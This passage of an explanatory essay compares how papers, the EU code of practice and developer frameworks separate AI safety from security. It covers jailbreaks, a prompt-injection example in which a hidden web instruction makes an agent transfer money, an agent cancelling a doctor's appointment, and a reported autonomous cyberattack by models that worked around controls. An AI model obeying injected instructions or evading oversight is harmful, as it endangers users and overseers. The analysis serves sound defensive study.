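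Model B isn't secure either if an attacker can keep trying. With 50 attempts, each with an independent 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one works is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

Refusals alone therefore aren't enough, and the provider also needs to notice an account that makes dozens of similar attempts.

Because safety and security are measured differently, a guardrail that fails against determined attackers may still be worth having. Qi and colleagues note that training models to refuse reduces accidental harm, and they recommend evaluating it separately for ordinary users and for attackers. They treat watermarks, hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-generated, in the same way. A watermark helps people recognise AI-generated material when nobody tries to remove it, but someone who wants to remove it from a text can look for a version with the same meaning and no mark.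 A law that requires watermarks may therefore reduce accidental confusion without stopping deliberate deception.

Safety and security can also conflict. Training an image classifier on deliberately misleading pictures makes it harder to fool, but often makes it less accurate on ordinary ones. Qi and colleagues warn that this can make the model less safe to use.

The classification may also affect who pays for the damage. Qi and colleagues write that, under US law, a company that installed no guardrails could be liable when its model causes harm. If the company followed best practice and a user bypassed the guardrails, a court might decide that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. They stress that the law is unsettled. This reasoning is in tension with safety standards, which expect suppliers to plan for foreseeable misuse.

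### The source of the risk

Later authors have moved away from a strict division in different ways. Lin and colleagues, as described earlier, define safety and security by intent. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, instead start from the individual rule. The delivery company's agent could have their example rule, "refunds above $50 require approval". A customer may trick the agent into paying $80 without approval, or the agent may do it by mistake. Hong and colleagues call the same rule a security requirement when considering the trick and a safety requirement when considering the mistake.

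The study doesn't sort its requirements into safety and security, because the same rule often protects against both accidents and attacks. This is reasonable for the rules, but the measures that enforce them may have to differ. In the study's airline test, a check on cancellations compares the ticket's owner with a user identity that the agent supplies. This catches an agent that has picked the wrong ticket. But if the agent accepts whatever name the customer gives, an impostor can pass the check by giving the owner's name. To prevent this, the airline must first authenticate the customer. A checksum has the same limitation, since it catches accidental errors but not tampering by someone who can recompute it.

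Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the safety and security of AI agents to see what rules the agents were supposed to follow. They found that 61% had no stated rules and 24% had only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", with no definition of "unsafe". Only 9% had requirements that someone could verify from the agent's actions. The remaining 6% were unclear.

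Of the 25 benchmarks for agents with a limited task, such as handling airline tickets, five had verifiable rules for the agent as a whole. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents did, although one had verifiable rules for individual tasks. This fits the earlier argument that lists of hazards and threats depend on a fixed use. But the other 20 limited-task benchmarks also lacked such rules, so a fixed use makes the rules possible without ensuring that anyone writes them.

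Hong and colleagues then examined three sets of rules, for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and an assistant for medical records. Ordinary program code could enforce 74% of the rules, in most cases with a simple check before the agent used a tool. They call such checks symbolic guardrails. A correctly written check blocks a forbidden action every time, unlike a second AI model that judges the first one's behaviour. Code could enforce 94% of the rules for the in-car assistant and 82% for the airline agent, but only 60% for medical records, where AI models had written the rules because the original benchmark had none.

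The checks did not make the agents less useful. The table shows how often agents without the checks broke a rule that code could enforce, and how many tasks agents completed on the first attempt with and without the checks.

| Test and model | Runs that broke a rule, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
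| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Only the last two improvements were statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent receives an error message explaining its mistake and can then try a permitted way to finish the task. The difference between the two models on the airline test also suggests that newer models would break fewer rules even without checks. However, when simulated users tried to make the medical assistant break a rule, GPT-5's rate of rule-breaking rose from 23% to 62%.

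With the checks in place, no run broke an enforceable rule, because the checks reject any action that would break one. This doesn't show whether the runs followed the rules that code can't enforce, such as not making up information, keeping to a neutral tone and offering compensation only if the customer "explicitly" asks for it. A developer could replace the last rule with one that blocks compensation until the customer types the word "compensation". That would be easy to enforce, but customers who ask for their money back in other words would get nothing.

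### Safety as the umbrella

Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) define safety more broadly in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, from the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera. They use the term for preventing unacceptable outcomes to people, organisations or society, whether accidental or adversarial. Security is the part that protects the system and its assets against adversaries. Hong and colleagues treat a rule as a security requirement when an attacker is involved, but under this framework the resulting harm is also a safety matter.

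Two of their examples show what safety covers as an umbrella term. In the first, which involves no attacker, a user asks an agent to plan the day efficiently, and it cancels a doctor's appointment to make more time for work. In the second, an agent reads a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to transfer money, and it makes the transfer. This prompt injection is easier to classify than a jailbreak because the attacker is an outsider and the user is the victim, but the harm to the user still counts under safety.

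The umbrella definition is consistent with ISO/IEC's view that the cause of a risk doesn't matter to whether a system is safe. It also stops a safety team from excluding attacks. But Ghosh and colleagues then use "safety" and "security" interchangeably because security problems and other problems can both harm users, even though their own tests need the distinction.

They released records of more than 10,000 runs of an NVIDIA research assistant, divided into a security part and a safety part. Both parts consist mainly of attacks. The security part tests whether an attacker can compromise the assistant, and the safety part tests whether an attacker can make it produce harmful content. The label therefore depends on the kind of outcome, not on whether there was an attacker. Someone who knew only Hong and colleagues' definitions would expect the safety part to contain accidents.

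### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act has separate obligations for general-purpose models, and extra ones for the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ elementary calculations. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Commission released the code on 10 July 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

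The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the most advanced group, and its drafters assumed this would mean 5 to 15 companies. A provider describes scenarios for each systemic risk, rather than listing every use, and sets measurable tiers based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The provider can therefore test how dangerous the model's abilities would be if someone misused them, even if it does not know every customer.

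The chapter has separate commitments for safety and security mitigations. Safety mitigations include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its inputs and outputs, and giving access only to vetted users at first. The chapter requires these to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaking as an example. Security mitigations protect the model, and the buildings and computers that hold it, from theft and unauthorised release or access. The provider must state which attackers, including insiders, it intends these mitigations to withstand.

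The code thus places defences against jailbreaks under safety, although Qi and colleagues call a jailbreak a security failure. Both commitments deal with people who intend harm, so malice doesn't separate them. In practice, the safety measures control what people can do with the model, and the security measures control who can get hold of it.

| Event | Does a protection fail against an unauthorised act? | Could it cause serious harm? | Measures in the EU code |
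|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak produces a rude poem | yes | no | none needed for systemic risk |
| A jailbreak produces real help with a weapon | yes | yes | safety |
| A thief copies the weights of a leading model | yes | yes, if the thief or a buyer misuses them | security |
| An employee secretly copies the same weights | yes | yes, for the same reason | security, which must cover insiders |

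The division is less clear-cut in the risk assessment. If a systemic risk isn't acceptable, the provider must add safety measures, security measures or both, and then assess the risk again. It must also leave a safety margin in case somebody gets round the measures. The requirements are therefore separate, but the provider makes a single judgement about the total risk, as the two-detector example showed was necessary. The code is clearer on this point than the European drafts for high-risk systems.

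In the code, security is a means to safety. The security commitment is meant to keep systemic risks acceptable. It doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download, since securing the weaker model would do little to protect the public.

The security commitment also ends when a provider makes the weights public, since nobody can then steal them. But anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the provider can no longer monitor use or block accounts. The code requires safety measures to take the form of release into account and lists retraining attacks as another example of adversarial pressure. A provider that publishes its weights therefore has to rely on safeguards that still work when other people run or modify the model, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

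### The developers' own frameworks

Leading developers have voluntary frameworks that make a similar division. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a deployment standard that makes models harder to use for catastrophic harm and a security standard that protects the weights. The two standards involve different work. In an October 2024 plan, which Anthropic (2026) keeps in its record of policy changes, the deployment safeguards consist of access controls, immediate filtering, slower analysis of conversations and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. The security safeguards include requiring several people to approve access to the weights and planting fake weights to detect intruders.

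In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combined safety and security in one argument. It recommends that a developer whose model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons should show that such people won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using its products or by stealing the model's weights. The safety and security measures remain separate, but the argument would fail if either had a gap. The latest version Anthropic (2026) lists is 3.4, effective from 8 July.

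OpenAI and Google DeepMind made much the same division in their 2025 frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed safeguards against malicious users separately from security controls, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework distinguished measures against misuse from measures against theft of the weights. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also used separate headings for safety and security mitigations in its template for such frameworks.

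The methods don't divide as neatly as the headings. Anthropic uses security methods to test its safeguards against misuse, paying outsiders who find jailbreaks (a bug bounty) and having its own testers act as attackers. For the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) set the goal of an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants combined. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons filters. This shows that the company has become better at looking for weaknesses, but as with a penetration test, undiscovered ones may remain.

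### A system that behaves like an adversary

*AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems in July 2026, and that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried it out. A system that works around people's controls to pursue a goal can act like an adversary even though no person intended the harm. We therefore can't classify such harm as accidental or malicious unless we decide whether the system's own goals count as intent.

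Developers have to guard against such behaviour whether they call it a safety problem or a security problem. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy includes plans to log all critical development work and check the logs for worrying behaviour by "insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)", which extends the security category of insider to the model. The EU code instead classes defences against a model that subverts its own safeguards as safety mitigations.

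## What goes wrong when one word covers both?

The German word *Sicherheit* and the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can each mean safety or security. A German notice about the delivery cart's *Sicherheit* could concern its brakes or its passwords. English has two words, but people who work on AI often use "safety" for both subjects and several others.

### Defining the terms first

Germany's standards bodies met this problem in their roadmap for AI standards. DIN's German brochure lists one of the roadmap's nine topics as "Sicherheit", which covers both meanings, so the English edition calls it "Security/safety". An English flyer from DIN defines safety as protecting the people who interact with an AI system and security as preventing misuse of its data.

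In the roadmap, DIN and DKE point out the double meaning and adopt ISO/IEC's definitions of safety, risk and harm before they discuss AI and safety. Some cases remain awkward. For example, they say that a power station failure affects the availability of electricity and isn't really a safety issue, then add that a power cut can still hurt people. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the failure would be a safety issue if such injuries were likely or serious enough.

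DIN and DKE also had to deal with two meanings of "risk". Under the AI Act, then still a draft, every safety-relevant AI system counted as "high-risk". In ISO/IEC's sense, the risk from such a system can be anything from marginal to very high. The crossing controller could therefore be "high-risk" under the Act and still pose a low risk in ISO/IEC's sense.

The German solution takes only a page or two of definitions. It works for people who read a document from the beginning, but not for someone who sees only a heading or one line in a list of risks.

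### A Chinese word for security

In May 2026, Xingyu Zhao of Wuhan University proposed a more permanent solution, asking Chinese computer scientists and engineers to keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保) for security. *Anbao* already refers to guarding people and places, as in the name of a liaison arrangement between China's embassy in Peru and the Peruvian police. Zhao prefers it to *anfang*, which suggests burglar alarms and surveillance cameras.

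Chinese engineers can distinguish some narrower subjects by adding a word, as in "functional *anquan*" for functional safety and "information *anquan*" for information security, but they have no similar way to distinguish safety from security in general. Translated literally, "security-informed safety" becomes something like "*anquan*-informed *anquan*". Even the narrower terms are used inconsistently. Three Chinese national standards have "cybersecurity" in their English titles but "information security" in their Chinese ones.

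Zhao's main example is the forged update described earlier, which gets past a self-driving vehicle's signature check. He argues that if the review documents call both the vehicle's hazards and the attack "*anquan* problems", a reviewer may check only the hazard analysis and never ask what protects the vehicle against forged updates.

The example is plausible but hypothetical, and Zhao doesn't cite a real case. An English-speaking reviewer with no training in security might overlook the same things. The German railway guideline described earlier deals carefully with attackers, even though German has one word for both safety and security. To test how much the vocabulary matters, researchers could give two groups of Chinese reviewers the same flawed safety case, using *anquan* throughout in one version and separate words for safety and security in the other. They would then count how many reviewers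 in each group asked about the signature check.

Zhao answers three objections to his proposal:

- *It is too late to change established names.* Zhao considers this the strongest objection, because laws, standards, textbooks and professional qualifications all use *anquan*. He would leave official names alone and introduce *anbao* in new papers, courses and project documents, with the official name beside it at first. He adds that delay makes the problem worse, as people build the ambiguous word into requirement templates, review checklists and databases.
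- *"Anbao" doesn't sound like a computing term.* Neither did "firewall", which came from building, or "sandbox", which came from children's play. Zhao thinks the word's association with public protection is useful, because security involves more than cryptography and scanning for vulnerabilities.
- *Safety and security are too closely connected to separate.* Zhao replies that the causes, symptoms and treatment of a disease are connected too, but doctors still need a word for each. Engineers can't easily study how security affects safety if they have the same name for both.

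The last reply is the most convincing. A transition would be more disruptive than the first reply implies, because the same subject would have two names in the meantime and a search for one could miss documents that use the other.

A separate word could even make the reviewer's mistake more likely. Zhao's abstract describes safety as freedom from intolerable "nonadversarial harm", which is narrower than ISO/IEC's definition. A reviewer who learned that meaning might treat the forged update as an *anbao* problem for somebody else and leave it out of the safety review. The new word would help only if *anquan* still covered injuries that attackers cause.

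### How "safety" widened in English

English has separate words for safety and security, but Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety" has widened in two directions in discussions of AI. They take the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it to describe how words about harm gradually cover more. In the 1970s, for instance, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. Its meaning crept *vertically* when people applied it to milder behaviour, such as a single unintended slight, and *horizontally* when they applied it to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or abusing someone online.

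To show that the meaning of safety has widened, Fearnley and Habli start from the definition common in safety science, which is essentially ISO/IEC's. They compare it with what researchers, governments and campaigning organisations include under AI safety. In safety science, harm to health has mostly meant death, physical injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. Fearnley and Habli chose this definition as their baseline because many researchers see AI safety as part of the same tradition, standards such as IEC 61508 use it, and safety engineers broadly agree on it.

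Fearnley and Habli's examples of vertical creep are milder harms to health, such as anxiety after conversations with a chatbot or compulsive use of social media. Their examples of horizontal creep include biased decisions about jobs and loans, false news that weakens trust in democratic institutions, and a superintelligent system that escapes human control. The last example fits less neatly, since a catastrophe that killed people would be harm to health under the oldest definition. They count loss of control as a new kind of harm partly because people also fear losing their ability to shape their own future.

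The comparison shows that these wider meanings exist, but not how common they are or when they spread, because Fearnley and Habli didn't count uses of the word over time. They acknowledge that they are comparing general safety with AI safety, as well as earlier meanings with later ones. Some of the apparent creep may therefore come from AI researchers who gave the word their own meaning, while engineers who design brakes kept using it as before.

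The wider use of "safety" has drawn complaints. After the first international summit on AI safety in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas objected that the summit's declaration had stretched the word to include "Pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli also mention "safetywashing", in which someone presents a more capable model as a safer one. They don't decide whether the wider use is good or bad overall.

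Most of this widening concerns which harms count. It has little to do with the difference between safety and security, because people can cause an old harm or a new one by accident or on purpose.

### Safety and doing what was intended

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes a different confusion. The security company Trail of Bits first published the paper on 7 March 2023, before the developers' safety frameworks discussed earlier, although it did not appear on a preprint site until June 2026.

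Khlaaf argues that AI developers often equate safety with *alignment*, which means that a system's goals and behaviour match human values. To an engineer, alignment is an ordinary system requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do. Safety requirements come from asking what harm the system could cause, even when it does what people want.

Khlaaf illustrates the difference with two requirements for an automated car. The system requirement is that the car moves into the correct lane for its next turn. The safety requirement is that it doesn't cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that cuts in front of others to reach its turn meets the system requirement but violates the safety requirement.

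The safety requirement is also precise enough to test. Suppose the automated car changes lanes at 30 km/h in front of a car doing 50 km/h, a difference of about 5.6 metres per second. For the other driver to brake no harder than the limit, the gap must be at least:

5.6² / (2 × 2) ≈ 8 metres

The driver needs another 5.6 metres for each second of reaction time. "The car shall respect other road users" expresses a human value, but a tester wouldn't know from it to measure that gap.

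Khlaaf argues that somebody has to assess a system's risks even if it is aligned with human values, because it can meet a well-meant specification and still cause harm that nobody thought of. This answers the objection that an aligned car would leave enough room because avoiding harm is itself a human value. Khlaaf is right, and ISO/IEC's procedure for reducing risk depends on the same point. Alignment can still contribute to safety, because a system that ignores what people want may be dangerous too.

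The same paper criticises how AI developers borrow security terms. In computer security, *red-teaming* means staging an attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. AI developers use the word for trying to get harmful answers out of a language model, which Khlaaf would call boundary testing or stress testing. Hospital staff who read about a developer's "red-teaming" might assume that somebody had tested the company's defences against intruders. Khlaaf warns that such terms can create a false sense of assurance. The evidence for this is how AI researchers use the words, not accidents caused by the confusion.

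### Risk thresholds in defence

Khlaaf and West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, apply this criticism to military AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", their term for keeping established terms such as "safety" and "safety case" while replacing the demanding methods behind them with vaguer ones.

Their main concern is the *risk threshold*, the level of risk above which somebody must act. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Starr believed that in a democracy, experts should calculate a risk but society should decide how much of it to accept. The safety integrity levels described earlier also express thresholds as numbers.

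Khlaaf and West find nothing comparable in AI companies' promises that a model will not undermine safety measures on its own or cause a "large-scale catastrophe". The promises don't give a probability or define the key words. Khlaaf and West also criticise Google DeepMind for saying that a safety case helps to set a target. Traditionally, the target comes from a risk analysis, and the safety case then shows that the system meets it. A developer that sets the target in its own safety case can choose one it already meets.

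They fear that officials responsible for military risks will approve a weak system because its documents contain familiar terms. They also object to judging military systems by general tests of what a model can do. Aviation authorities, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying flying machines in general.

Khlaaf and West are right that a safety claim without a threshold is weaker than one with a threshold. It is harder to show that the new vocabulary has made any military system more dangerous, because their evidence is mainly company frameworks and government plans.

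Going back to the older terms wouldn't supply the missing thresholds. DIN and DKE concluded in 2022 that engineers couldn't yet meaningfully apply integrity levels to AI, because they had too little experience of using it where lives were at stake. Companies may therefore leave out a threshold because nobody knows how to calculate whether a model meets it. Khlaaf and West could answer that a system whose risk nobody can calculate doesn't belong in a weapon. That position is reasonable and doesn't depend on which terms we use.

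### Malicious use under "safety"

The broad use of "safety" also has good arguments behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is the latest edition of a review of the scientific evidence by a large group of experts. Its chapter on risks has three headings:

- "Risks from malicious use" covers criminal activity, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- "Risks from malfunctions" covers unreliable systems and loss of control.
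- "Systemic risks" covers effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

Malicious use takes up about half of the chapter. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, explains the heading as covering cases where someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm. A chemical attack planned with a chatbot's help fits well as a safety problem under the ISO/IEC definition, which applies whatever the cause of a risk. It fits less well as a security problem if the chatbot answered an ordinary question and nobody had to defeat any protection. Anyone who distinguishes safety from security by intent would still expect to find it in a report on AI security. The safety report's sections on jobs and autonomy, however, go beyond ISO/IEC's definition of harm.

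A broad term can also reveal harms that a narrow one hides. Suppose that 1 in 100 pedestrians uses a wheelchair, and that the delivery cart's network misses 1 in 100 wheelchair users but only 1 in 2,000 other people. Its overall miss rate is:

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.0006

The cart easily meets its requirement to miss no more than 1 pedestrian in 1,000, although it is 20 times as likely to miss someone in a wheelchair. A safety team that leaves discrimination to another department may never calculate the separate rates. The harm it overlooks includes physical injury, so the team would also be failing at its traditional job.

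Fearnley and Habli see a further advantage for safety cases in letting "safety" refer to many harms. It gives the people who write a safety case a reason to specify which harms they mean, who might suffer them, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. They lose this advantage if they use the broad word without these details.

### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced that the government's AI Safety Institute, which studies and tests advanced AI models, would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications". He mentioned chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also announced a new team on criminal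 misuse that would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which he said other government programmes were addressing.

The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported fears that the institute would move away from safety towards national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was among those concerned. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of advanced AI.

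The government played down the change. In a statement to Parliament, Kyle said the new name matched the priorities the team had always had, and Fortune (2025) quoted the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying its focus had been on security "from the start". But the institute's original remit was wider. According to The Independent, Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister when the institute was founded in 2023, promised it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Fearnley and Habli also cite a 2024 government document that lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the institute's "safety-relevant properties". So the stated remit shrank, even if the staff had always spent most of their time on security.

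The institute's work still extends well beyond crime and national security. Its first grant fund under the new name offered up to £200,000 per project, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The fund covered the oversight and control of highly capable systems, as well as the protection of critical industries and the prevention of misuse. Kyle's letter had also warned that some risks might come "from the models themselves". The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its mission in terms that would suit either name, as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, along with research and work on mitigations.

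Zhao opens his proposal by citing the renaming as evidence that "safety" and "security" aren't interchangeable in English. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, because "security" in the new name mainly means national security and protection from crime, not the protection of AI systems against attackers.

### Words and priorities

We can check whether a dispute is only about words by describing the harm without using "safety" or "security". Suppose two of the delivery cart's engineers disagree about whether a taped stop sign is a safety problem. If they agree that the cart might hit a cyclist, and agree on what tests it needs and who should do them, a glossary can settle their remaining disagreement. Clearer terms could also help Zhao's reviewer and the hospital that misunderstands "red-teaming", because both would otherwise assume that work had been done when it hadn't.

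Clearer definitions wouldn't settle the argument about the British institute. Kyle said clearly that it would not focus on bias, and critics objected because they disagreed with him about which harms deserved the institute's staff and money. Similarly, even if Khlaaf and West persuaded every defence ministry to adopt their definition of safety, each ministry would still have to decide how many deaths to accept.

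Names can influence such decisions because the boundaries of a field help determine which risks receive funding and whose expertise counts, as Fearnley and Habli point out. But an institute can drop a subject without changing its name, or change its name and keep the subject. Someone worried about biased lending would learn more from the budgets and results of the programmes that Kyle said were dealing with bias than from the name of the institute that had stopped working on it.
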